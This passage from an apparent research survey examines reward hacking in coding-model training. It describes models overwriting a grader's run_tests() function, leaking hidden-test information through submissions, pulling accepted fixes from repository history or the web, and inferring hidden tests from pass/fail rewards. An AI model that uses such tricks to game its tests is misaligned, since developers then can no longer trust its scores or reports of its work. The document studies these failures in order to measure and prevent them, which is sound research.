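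Training improved the models only slightly, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP problems and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+, so a gap of 0.75 points would be a fair part of the gain. The weak tests did little damage in absolute terms in this experiment, but they may still have kept the model from learning a noticeable part of what it could have learned.

The result on false positives is more directly relevant to whether a stronger model can outpace the tests. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded attempts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The data are consistent with no trend, which is what we would expect from the idealised policy.

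Zhang distinguishes two ways for a policy to collect undeserved rewards. In *selection*, the policy already makes certain mistakes and the suite accepts them. In *learned exploitation*, training teaches the policy to produce wrong programs because they pass, so they should become more common. Several findings fit selection better. Untrained models already gave the same characteristic wrong outputs. On 9 of the 11 problems or error patterns Zhang checked, these outputs were about as common or more common before training than after, among attempts that passed the weak tests. On the most productive of these, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different from one another, so the policy hadn't converged on a single exploit.

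The leaks could also be predicted before training. Zhang drew 16 solutions per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the extra ones. On problems that showed leaks in this sample, 45.9% of the rewarded attempts during training were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other problems.

These counts assume the extra tests are correct, but some aren't. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded false positives in the main experiment and confirmed that about 48% of them, well over a thousand programs, were wrong. The interval runs from 36% to 61% because the errors cluster on certain problems. The rest had other causes, such as faulty extra tests or inputs that the problem didn't allow.

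The share of false positives also did not grow in two more models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and it fell slightly in the DeepSeek model. Zhang then trained both from the start for 800 steps, in case 400 had been too few, and the share again did not grow. This is reasonably strong evidence for the DeepSeek model, but the test on the Llama model would probably have missed a rise of about four points.

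The experiment is the best available evidence that a policy can train against a leaky test suite without exploiting it more and more. But the models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, wrote short functions, and had no shell or project to explore. They also became only slightly better at programming, so the experiment is weak evidence about what happens when a policy gets much stronger.

### Loopholes that training can find

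Other researchers have given small models a loophole on purpose. In one case, they gave Qwen3-4B medium and hard LeetCode problems. The grader called a function named `run_tests()`, which a submission could replace by defining its own function with the same name. The prompt included the function's name but not the fact that the model could overwrite the function.

Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit the loophole in 0.09% of its attempts. It learned to exploit it after roughly 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, about 79% of its answers to new problems passed only because they replaced the test function with the model's own, and another 14% were correct but also replaced the function. A model trained without the loophole hardly ever did this.

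Nobody changed the grader during the run, so the submissions that overwrite `run_tests()` had been among its false positives from the start.

Here, selection and learned exploitation differ only in degree. The untrained model used the trick in 0.09% of attempts, so training had something to select, but only about one in 70 groups of 16 attempts would contain an example. Training made the trick the model's normal behaviour, which didn't happen with any of the mistakes in Zhang's experiment.

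The idealised update from before helps to explain the difference. Suppose the policy chooses between honest work and a trick that passes on every task. If honest work passes with probability *p*, which we hold constant, the odds of choosing the trick grow at each step by a factor of

*e*^(*η*(1 − *p*))

The exponent is 0.8*η when honest work passes 20% of the time and 0.1*η when it passes 90% of the time, so the trick takes eight times as many steps to spread in the second case. A stronger policy should therefore have less to gain from a trick, since it can earn the reward honestly, but it may also be more likely to find one. A wrong program that passes on only one task doesn't spread this way, because rewarding it doesn't encourage the same behaviour on other tasks.

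Training does not always teach models to exploit loopholes in their tests. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, some trivial and some difficult. The group, which does open research on language models, trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on these problems, using many variations of the set-up. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. Many apparent hacks were genuine attempts to solve the problem, with bugs that weak tests missed.

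One plausible reason is that no single trick worked on all the problems, so the model had less of a common habit to learn. The choice of model may matter too. EleutherAI later trained several models on written examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 others. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B (an open model from OpenAI) were about equally good at finding them, at about 35% each. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

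Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that earlier training can make this difference. Their task is an arithmetic puzzle in two files, one for the solution and one for the test, and the model may change both. It can solve the puzzle, rewrite the test so it always passes, or replace the target number with one it can reach. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzle.

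The researchers then trained models on about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini before starting reinforcement learning. They had kept only examples that passed the test, but about 1.2% of those were cheats. After this training, several models that had not cheated before learned to do so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of the puzzles. The smaller models mostly cheated much less, but Llama3.1-8B hardly cheated at all, so size does not fully explain the difference.

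When Khalifa and colleagues used a smaller set of examples and raised the share of cheats to between 5% and 20%, three small models learned to cheat too, so their resistance depended partly on how much cheating they had seen. This makes the 6.9% of wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data a little more worrying, although most of those were probably ordinary mistakes, which wouldn't necessarily teach a model to cheat on its tests.

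### A frontier model on long tasks

All the models in these training experiments are small compared with those that leading companies release. METR (2026), which evaluates such models, ran into the problem in June when it tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using a strategy that the task forbids.

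GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the result depended mostly on how METR scored it:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software.

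That fits the idea that stronger models exploit frozen tests more, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. This was an evaluation, so we don't know whether the model learned the behaviour from test-based rewards or somewhere else. METR also thinks that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat. And a higher rate could reflect a greater willingness to cheat rather than greater skill, as in EleutherAI's comparison of Qwen and GPT-OSS.

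The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours shows how much can depend on the false positives. A training reward that accepted the same attempts would have treated them as successes. The cheating also seems to have affected some of the hardest tasks most, because when METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

### What would reconcile the findings

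Zhang's flat error rates and the spread of the `run_tests()` trick are compatible if a policy can exploit a suite more and more only when the same behaviour works on many problems. The weak MBPP tests accepted a different ordinary mistake on each problem, which left the policy little to generalise, whereas overwriting the test function worked on every problem. On this view, the number of wrong programs a suite accepts matters less than whether one simple behaviour produces many of them.

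The attack on SWE-bench Verified suggests how skill could matter even when no single trick works everywhere. Reading the task, guessing what the tests check and writing code for only those cases is also a general habit. A weak model would gain little from it, because its attempts would usually fail. If a model succeeds at this with probability *a*, the factor in the idealised update becomes *e*^(*η*(*a* − *p*)), so the habit spreads only if *a* is greater than *p*. Both numbers should rise as a policy improves, so the result depends on which is higher on the tasks it trains on. On easy tasks, honest work will probably succeed more often. Gaming the tests may succeed more often on tasks that the policy can rarely solve but whose tests are easy to satisfy.

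This would explain why stronger models look more reliable on short Python problems and less reliable on METR's long tasks. It is only a hypothesis, and the simple formula leaves out a lot, including the effort of looking for an exploit and any learned reluctance to cheat.

To test this directly, researchers would train models of clearly different strength against the same frozen repository tasks, give them all a shell, and include tasks they can seldom solve. They would then have to use much stronger tests to count the wrong solutions that passed, and read the trajectories to find correct solutions obtained illegitimately. Countdown-Code comes closest because it trained eight models against one unchanging environment, but its models are small and its loophole is easy to see. If the share of passes that were wrong or illegitimate fell with model strength on easy tasks and rose on hard ones,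 Stroebl and colleagues' results and METR's would both hold for the kinds of task they studied. If that share fell on both, the cheating METR saw would more likely come from how GPT-5.6 Sol was trained than from how capable it is.

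## Hidden tests

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol could get information about hidden tests through its own submissions. Developers still have good reason to hide the tests that produce the reward, because a policy that can read them can cheat much more easily. Hiding a test limits the policy's information but doesn't change which programs the test accepts, so the protection depends on what the policy can guess, look up or learn from its rewards.

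### What hiding prevents

A model that can read the tests can copy the expected outputs into its code or write special cases for the tested inputs. If it can also edit the test files, it can weaken or delete the tests. *ImpossibleBench* measures how often models cheat in these ways by giving them tasks that no honest solution can pass. Its tasks come from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-competition problems, with tests that Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote to contradict the task descriptions. For example, a test might require the code to report that 7 is not prime. The prompt told models to follow the description when the two conflicted, so every pass counts as cheating.

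When models could read and edit the tests, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong. On LiveCodeBench it passed only 2.9% of such tasks. More capable models generally cheated more on the SWE-bench tasks, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Hiding the tests cut the cheating rate on SWE-bench to nearly zero. It also made the models worse at the original tasks, perhaps because tests help an agent work out what the task requires. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored performance on the original tasks. Read-only access worked well against Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but models could still write special cases or interfere with how the tests compared values.

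The near-zero rate shows that hiding tests stops models from fitting their code to tests they have read, but it is weak evidence about other ways to cheat. The SWE-bench part kept only altered tests that reject the original fix, so a model that looked up that fix would gain nothing. The experiment also did not train any model against the hidden tests.

### Visible tests of parts and hidden tests of the whole

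If a date function fails on 29 February and the suite never checks that day, hiding the suite won't reveal the bug. Hiding it may make such a gap harder for the policy to target, since the attackers in the SWE-bench Verified audit could see the fail-to-pass tests, but the policy can also write the bug by accident.

Developers can base the reward on hidden tests, or they can leave hidden tests out of the reward and use them only to check the finished work. Tests left out of the reward are called *held-out tests*.

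Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used held-out tests to see how much visible tests miss. They gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser with about 1,500 lines in its reference version to an operating system kernel with about 110,000. For each task, the agents received a specification and an average of 59 visible tests, each checking a single feature. They could run these tests and revise their code repeatedly. A held-out suite, averaging 93 tests, then tested the features in combination. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test does both in one query.

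The gap is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of held-out tests passed. Nearly all agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their held-out scores differed widely. The gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, according to the abstract. The figure in the main text is 27 points and applies to the 90th percentile, meaning the runs with unusually large gaps. The fit is loose, with an *R*² of 0.21. Code size is therefore a better predictor of how bad the worst runs can get than of the result of any one run.

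Some of the gap is clearly hacking. One agent had to build a compiler. It wrote a real one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the same run, it built a 2,900-line lookup table of precomputed answers that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search procedure kept the lookup table because it selected for the visible score.

But a gap can also arise without cheating. Suppose a program has five features, and each passes its own test but works in only 95% of situations where the features are combined. If the failures are independent, all five work together 0.95⁵ of the time, or about 77%. The program then scores 100% on the visible tests and about 77% on the held-out ones, a gap of 23 points.

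Most of the failures that Zhao and colleagues inspected were like this. In one database, every feature worked alone, but the features didn't share the information needed for combined queries. The database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. The researchers don't consider this deliberate hacking, and they found that deliberate exploits were rare. They still count the whole gap between visible and held-out scores as reward hacking, because the held-out tests add no requirements to the specification. The held-out tests are fair for that reason, but an agent can also fail them because the work is hard.

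When they added combined tests to the visible suite, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work but had lacked the feedback. On the compiler task the gap rose by 25 points, and on several others it hardly changed.

An unfinished database and a fake compiler are both false positives for a reward based on the visible tests, but the distinction matters for predicting what happens as models improve. Better programmers should leave fewer features unfinished, and stronger models did have smaller gaps in this experiment. Stronger models might also be better at building fake compilers, but such cases were too rare to affect the trend much. The results suggest that visible tests overstate the quality of large programs, but they don't show stronger models outpacing the tests.

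### How well held-out tests detect hacking

Held-out tests can also miss misbehaviour, especially when they resemble the visible ones. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems along with the test cases and the script that ran them. They secretly removed 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. If a solution passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one, they treated it as a possible hack.

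On the 145 problems with clear descriptions, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4 produced six solutions that passed the visible tests but failed the held-out ones. One was a hack, three were heuristics (partial methods that happened to suit the given cases), and two were honest attempts. Three more heuristics passed both sets of tests. So the held-out tests caught four of the seven bad solutions that had passed the visible tests, and wrongly flagged two honest ones.

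An LLM judge that read the code was highly effective in clear cases, and the held-out tests improved detection very little. Human reviewers examined only 27 cases that the detectors had singled out, so a hack that fooled every detector would not appear in the results. The comparison therefore somewhat favours the detectors as a group.

The held-out tests probably did poorly because Gabor and colleagues drew them at random from the same collection as the visible ones. If no test in that collection checks a certain kind of input, neither the visible nor the held-out tests will check it. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by writing held-out tests of a different kind.

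A held-out test also stops being independent once developers act on its results. If they save twenty versions of a model and release the one with the best held-out score, the test has influenced which model they release. When hidden tests produce the reward, their results influence the model after every batch of attempts.

### What the reward reveals

A policy can learn something about a test without reading it, because each reward tells it whether an attempt passed. If a share *p* of attempts passes, the average information in one pass-or-fail verdict is

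*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits

The average information in a pass/fail result peaks at one bit, when half the attempts pass. It is about 0.29 bits at a pass rate of 5%, and zero if every attempt passes or every attempt fails.

Each verdict reveals at most one bit, but training produces many verdicts. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents with 8 attempts at each of 64 tasks per step. That produces 512 verdicts per step, so 300 steps could reveal at most 153,600 bits, or about 19 kilobytes. The real amount is lower because, in their ordinary runs, only about 26 to 31 of the 64 groups of attempts per step contained both passes and failures, and the policy could learn nothing from the rest. The information is also spread over many tasks, and a task that comes up ten times reveals at most 80 bits about its own tests.

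Even so, a few hundred verdicts can be enough to work out which inputs a small suite checks. In the earlier example, a function answers yes or no for 256 inputs, and a hidden suite checks 20 of them. A program with random answers has a one-in-a-million chance of passing, so a policy that only guesses will learn almost nothing. But once the policy has a program that passes, it can change one answer at a time and check whether the program still passes. After 256 more attempts, it will have identified the 20 tested inputs and can return anything for the rest.

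If the grader reported how many tests passed, the policy could infer hidden tests starting from any program. An all-or-nothing reward reveals less about the tests. It reveals the most when the policy already passes about half the time, so hidden tests can become easier to infer as the policy improves toward that rate.

GRPO can have a similar effect on a small scale, though it doesn't search as methodically. When the SWE-Gym test checked for an exact error message, for example, each reward pushed the policy towards that wording. Most of what the policy learns from the rewards may still be useful, since a pass is usually some evidence that the code is right.

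### How far the theory of held-out data applies

Statisticians have a similar problem when they repeatedly check new ideas against the same held-out data. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies this problem in machine-learning competitions, where contestants submit predictions and see a score but not the right answers. It describes an attack for yes-or-no questions that requires no understanding of the subject. The contestant submits many random sets of answers, keeps those that do at least as well as chance, and takes a majority vote among them on each question.

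Each set of answers the contestant keeps matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With *k* submissions and *n* hidden answers, the final score beats chance by an amount proportional to √(*k*/*n*), so quadrupling the submissions doubles the advantage. The method does no better than guessing on new questions.

Their remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only when it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Contestants can submit as often as they like and still learn little, because a score can improve by that margin only a limited number of times.

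*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a general version of this argument. An analyst who has received *b* bits of feedback could have received at most 2*ᵇ* different messages. If the held-out data would mislead the analyst with probability at most *β* after any one fixed message, the overall risk is at most 2*ᵇβ*. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) notes that the Ladder's guarantee also comes from limiting the length of the exchange.

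The guarantee runs out quickly when the held-out set is small. For *n* random examples, a standard bound on the chance that a score is off by more than *ε* is 2*e*^(−2*ε*²*n*). With 4,000 examples and an error of 5 points, the combined bound exceeds 100% after 28 bits and no longer guarantees anything. With an error of 10 points and 50 examples, about the size of many test suites, this happens after one bit.

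Problems don't necessarily arise when a bound guarantees nothing. Blum and Hardt also examined a real competition with 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions, and found little sign that contestants had fitted their answers to the public scores. Most contestants were presumably trying to predict well rather than extract the hidden answers. A policy in training might behave the same way.

Neither paper studies rewards for code, and some of their assumptions don't hold for code. The Ladder's guarantee assumes that the hidden examples are a random sample of the cases that matter. Programmers choose tests by hand, often around one bug, so a suite can be unrepresentative even before the policy has learned anything about it. The theory also allows for an analyst who uses each bit of information as cleverly as possible, while training makes small adjustments to a network that has to handle thousands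 of tasks.

The remedy doesn't transfer easily to training either. The Ladder works by withholding information, but a policy that receives the same reward for nearly every attempt can't learn. Zhu and colleagues pushed pass rates towards 50%, where each verdict is most informative, and their 14-billion-parameter model reached its earlier best score on SWE-bench Verified about twice as fast. The feedback that makes training efficient also gives the policy more information about the hidden tests.

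A developer could measure the leak by giving each task a second hidden suite that never affects the reward. If the policy were fitting to the first suite, the gap between the two pass rates would grow during training. Zhang's experiment came close to this, and its share of false positives stayed flat, which is some evidence that the leak is small for short functions and small models.

### Answers found elsewhere

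A policy can pass hidden tests without knowing anything about them if it can find an existing solution. Tasks built from public projects are especially vulnerable to this, because someone has already published the fix.

*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a case at Poolside, a company that trains coding models. Over one weekend of reinforcement learning, a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, jumped by about 20% to roughly 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard. Its scores on other benchmarks did not jump, so the team investigated. They found that the task containers still held the project's later history, including the accepted fix, and that the model had learned to look there.

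This is close to outpacing, because the hidden tests stayed the same while training raised the score through illegitimate solutions. Adams and colleagues don't report what share of the passes came from the history, or whether the training tasks had the same flaw. The episode shows that a policy can pick up the habit during training, but not exactly how the reward encouraged it.

Even after the team removed the later history, agents looked for the fix on GitHub, which hosts many of the projects, and then in web archives and package registries. The team couldn't simply disconnect the network, because some tasks need it and programmers ordinarily search for information. One agent used published code for a similar problem as inspiration, which many programmers would consider good practice.

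Cursor, which makes a code editor and trains its own coding model, measured how much such leaks affect scores. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes a rerun of two benchmarks in a sealed environment. Cursor removed the project history and blocked the network except for approved package registries. These are the results on SWE-bench Multilingual, with each model at the highest effort setting listed:

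| Model | Open environment | Sealed environment | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's model) | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |

Each new Opus version solved more tasks in the sealed environment and also lost more points when Cursor sealed it. The GPT models show no such rise. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.6 again lost less than a point, while Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%.

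The drop in score understates how often a model used a published fix. An automated audit of 731 Opus 4.8 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro flagged 63% of the successful ones as having retrieved the fix. Those made up about 55% of all tasks, yet the score fell by only 14 points in the sealed environment. The model could apparently have solved most of those tasks by itself, so the drop doesn't reflect most of the illegitimate rewards.

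These figures come from Cursor itself, but its own model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro. The sealed environment also blocks honest uses of the network, such as reading documentation, so some of the drop may not be due to cheating. Jain adds that the size of the effect depends on the prompt.

Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, tested three open models on SWE-bench Multilingual after removing later history from the containers. The same three models also read each attempt and judged by majority vote whether the agent had tried to obtain the existing fix and whether it had succeeded.

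| Model | Tried, network on | Tried, network off | Solved the task with a shortcut, network on | Solved the task with a shortcut, network off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.7% | 58.7% | 35.7% | 15.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 84.7% | 83.3% | 63.9% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 90.1% | 91.0% | 72.1% | 26.3% |

Switching off the network made the shortcuts less successful but barely changed how often the models attempted them. The models could still write out a fix memorized from their training data, which no sandbox can prevent. Ludwig and colleagues count code rebuilt from memory as a shortcut, but whether it is cheating is debatable, since a programmer who remembers a solution normally gets credit for it.

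Shortcuts were much less useful on DeepSWE, where no model solved more than 7.7% of tasks with one. DeepSWE's tasks are original, so there should be less to find. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the weakest of the three models on DeepSWE, solved the highest share of tasks with a shortcut there but the lowest share on SWE-bench Multilingual.

Agents can sometimes access the hidden tests. Jain mentions an agent that obtained the hidden test files and copied an expected error message from them. *CoHARL* (2026) describes training in which a model also proposes changes to the software around the agent, including what the agent can read. In one search with a frozen policy, a safety check rejected all six proposals because each tried to restore access to the hidden tests. Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that more than one component of a system may be able to expose the tests.

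### Which models go looking

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) looked at what models do when there is no answer to find. The 20 tasks came from a private collection built on the large projects Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM. Gui blocked the network, removed later history from the repositories and let the agents read files but not change them. Eight models and a baseline, Claude Opus 4.8, each made three attempts at every task.

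Nearly every model searched for the fix at some point, first in the project's history and then, in some cases, across the whole file system. The study counts attempts and doesn't measure how many rewards such searches would earn. Some searches may have been ordinary exploration of an unfamiliar machine.

No model searched for the answer on two of the easiest-looking tasks, which asked for a corrected email address and one extra label for a file format. More models tended to search on harder tasks, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. This fits the earlier suggestion that an exploit spreads when it succeeds more often than honest work. Gui also argues that models learned the habit in training environments that leaked answers. Poolside's experience makes that plausible, but the study didn't observe any training.

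Opus 4.8 hardly searched. Its only flagged action was looking up installed packages on a task about a build failure, which Gui considers normal work. Yet Cursor's auditor found that it retrieved the fix in most of its successful attempts. The tasks, prompts and tools differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show how much one model's behaviour can vary.

Instructions can greatly reduce how often models try shortcuts. When Ludwig and colleagues told the models to build their own solutions, shortcut attempts on SWE-bench Multilingual fell to between 9% and 14%. In *ImpossibleBench*, where the models could see the tests, stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on one set of tasks. The models could still have looked for shortcuts but mostly didn't, so the reliability of hidden tests doesn't depend only on a model's skill. A model in training might learn to ignore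 such an instruction if shortcuts kept earning the reward.

Developers can also remove the answers from the environment. Gui cites SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a revised benchmark that removes leftover project history, hidden tests and revealing metadata. For a private task in a well-sealed container, the remaining risks are weak test coverage and whatever the policy can learn from its rewards.

Hidden tests can therefore stay the same while the protection they give changes with the model. The Opus results are the clearest example, because every version faced the same tests and only the later models gained much from the open environment. Newer versions differ in training and inclination as well as skill, so this doesn't prove that greater capability caused the change. But a developer can't certify an environment once and rely on it for later models, since Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing from leaks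 that raised Opus 4.8's score by 9 points.

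## Tests written by models

Even a perfectly sealed environment needs good tests, and programmers write them slowly, so developers often have a language model write them instead. This complicates the premise that a test suite has no learned part. Execution still decides whether a program passes, but a model chose the inputs and expected outputs. The test rejects correct programs if the model expects a wrong output, and accepts wrong ones if the model picks only easy inputs.

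### When the model writes the tests

How much this matters depends partly on when the model does the writing.

| When the model writes the tests | Where the learned part enters | What changes during training |
|---|---|---|
| Once, before training starts | In the choice of tests | Nothing in the grader |
| Anew for each attempt | In every verdict | The tests, but not the writer |
| While it trains alongside the policy | In every verdict | The tests and the writer |

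If a model writes the tests once and developers freeze them, as in the Qwen team's pipeline, the set of accepted programs is as fixed as it is for any other frozen suite.

A model that writes new tests for each attempt can target mistakes in that particular program, which a suite written in advance can't do. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* describes TestJack, which audits benchmark results by writing tests for requirements that each passing patch may violate. The paper reports that the audit rejected 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks.

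But then the writer reads the policy's code, which could influence the tests. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, trained a small model to write tests for a given program, so that a developer can pick the best of several candidates. The programs used in training were correct, and training penalized a test if its expected output differed from the program's. A model trained like this might learn to work out the expected output from the code instead of from the task. Given a program with a bug, it would then write a test that expects the buggy result. Shi and colleagues don't report this failure, but if it happened, it would give the policy some of the influence over the verdict that running code is supposed to prevent.

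### How CURE trains a coder and a tester

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a single model to write both programs and tests, using a method they call CURE. For each task, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. Each test has one input and one expected output. CURE runs every program on every one of these tests and on the ground-truth tests, which are trusted tests that come with the task. It records the results in a matrix with a row for each program and a column for each test, where 1 is a pass and 0 is a failure.

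CURE rewards a program for the number of ground-truth tests it passes, so the model's own tests don't affect that reward. It labels a program correct if the program passes all the ground-truth tests, and uses these labels to reward the model's tests.

The tester's reward depends on three probabilities:

- *p*ᵤ is the probability that a generated test is right.
- *p*₀₁ is the probability that a wrong program passes a right test.
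- *p*₀₀ is the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test.

The first digit refers to the program and the second to the test, with 0 for wrong and 1 for right. Wang and colleagues assume that a correct program passes every right test and fails every wrong one.

Now compare a correct program with a wrong one on a single generated test. The correct program comes out ahead if the test is right and the wrong program fails it, which has probability *p*ᵤ(1 − *p*₀₁). The wrong program comes out ahead if the test is wrong and it passes anyway, which has probability (1 − *p*ᵤ)*p*₀₀. Otherwise they tie. The correct program's average lead per test is therefore

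*μ* = *p*ᵤ(1 − *p*₀₁) − (1 − *p*ᵤ)*p*₀₀

If *μ* is positive and the tests are independent, the correct program becomes almost certain to pass more tests than the wrong one as the number of tests grows. With *m* tests, the probability is at least 1 − *e*^(−*μ*²*m*/8). If *μ* is negative, adding tests makes the wrong program more likely to score higher.

Suppose 80% of the tests are right, right tests pass 30% of wrong programs, and wrong tests pass 50% of them. Then the correct program's expected lead per test is *μ* = 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.46. With 16 tests, the correct program passes more tests than the wrong one about 99% of the time.

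Now suppose the coder improves and its remaining errors become subtler, so that right tests pass 70% of its wrong programs. *μ* falls to 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14, and the correct program wins only about 78% of the time. The same guarantee now requires about 11 times as many tests. If right tests passed more than 87.5% of wrong programs, *μ* would turn negative. The tester's skill is the same throughout, so *μ* measures how well the tester does against a particular coder. A tester with fixed weights can therefore become less effective as the coder improves.

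Counting passes also lets the grader tolerate a few wrong tests. If a program had to pass all 16, a correct one would succeed only when every test was right, which happens 2.8% of the time if each test has an 80% chance of being right.

CURE estimates *μ* for each test from the matrix. Suppose 6 of the 16 programs are correct. If all 6 pass a test and 7 of the 10 wrong programs fail it, the test gets a reward of 7. If any correct program fails the test, it gets a penalty of one for each wrong program that passes. A test that every program passes gets 0.

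Training improved Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's tests far more than its programs. On problems from the competition site Codeforces, the share of correct tests rose from 20.7% to 82.3%, while the share of correct programs rose from 7.3% to 12.1%.

Wang and colleagues also used ReasonFlux-Coder-4B, a tester they had trained with CURE, to grade the training of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. After 150 steps, the gains were comparable to those from ground-truth tests. This is encouraging for model-written rewards, but the tester was the better programmer despite being smaller. It solved 74.6% of LiveBench problems on its first attempt, while the 14B model solved 36.4% before this training. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a policy becomes more capable than its tester.

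### Why a tester learns to write easy tests

A simpler method, rewarding a test whenever every correct program passes it, would encourage models to test things that are hard to get wrong. For a sorting function, every correct program passes a test that sorts an empty list, but most incorrect programs pass it too. That test would earn the same reward as one with repeated and negative numbers, and the model would be less likely to get the expected output wrong.

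When Wang and colleagues tried this simpler reward, wrong programs passed 42.2% of right tests and 14.7% of wrong ones, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% under CURE's own reward. The difference is modest, but after only 100 steps both error rates were higher under the simpler reward, as expected.

Shi and colleagues ran into a related problem. When they rewarded tests only for running correctly, the model failed to write effective tests for difficult branches, the alternative paths that a program takes under different conditions. They then added a reward for *coverage*, the share of branches that a test runs. The model still favoured ordinary inputs and overlooked many boundary cases. So they replaced the coverage share *c* with

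(*e*^(*αc*) − 1) / (*e*^*α* − 1)

where a larger *α* puts more weight on the last few branches. With *α* = 3, for example, covering half the branches earns 0.18 instead of 0.5. Coverage is still an imperfect proxy, because a test can run a line of code without checking whether its result is right.

So a tester in training is a policy too, and it can exploit a weak reward just as a coder can.

### Training the tester against the coder

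In *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and Lee (2026) trained two separate copies of Qwen3-4B against each other. Their method, UTRL, needs a reference solution for each task but no ground-truth tests.

The tester writes a suite and the coder writes several programs. UTRL then discards every test that the reference solution fails. Most of the tester's reward is the share of programs that fail at least one of the remaining tests. If 4 out of 6 programs fail, this part is 0.667. The rest depends on how many tests the reference solution passes, with a minimum suite size so that the tester can't earn full marks with one trivial test.

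Then the tester stays fixed while the coder trains. The coder's reward is the share of the remaining tests that its program passes. The two stages repeat, so the tester next trains against a coder that has learned to pass its earlier tests.

Lee and colleagues measured the quality of the generated tests by having Qwen3-8B write 32 programs for each of 945 competition problems, then picking the program for each problem that passed the most tests. Without this selection, about 8% of the model's programs were correct.

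| Who wrote the tests used for selection | Selected programs that were correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 9.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with UTRL | 14.9% |

The benchmark's own tests reached about 20%, so the trained tester achieved roughly half the possible gain. UTRL's tests also worked well as a training reward. A coder trained on them solved 15.3% of the problems, close to the 15.9% solved by one trained on ground-truth tests. A coder trained on tests written by GPT-4o stayed below 12%.

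The most direct evidence on outpacing comes from the change between the two rounds. At the end of the first round, the tester's suites caught 62.6% of the coder's programs. After the coder had trained against this unchanged tester, they caught only 37.5%. Only about 15% of the coder's programs were correct even at the end of training. If the coder was no more accurate at this earlier stage, correct programs can't explain the whole 25-point drop, and at least 10 points must come from wrong programs that the tests no longer caught.

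The coder got more wrong programs past a tester that hadn't changed. The share of passing programs that were wrong may not have risen, though, because correct programs also became more common. When the tester resumed training, it caught 44.7% of wrong programs. A third round brought no notable improvement, and Lee and colleagues think a larger tester could keep improving for longer. Training the tester alongside the coder can help it catch more wrong programs again, but didn't guarantee that it would keep up with the coder.

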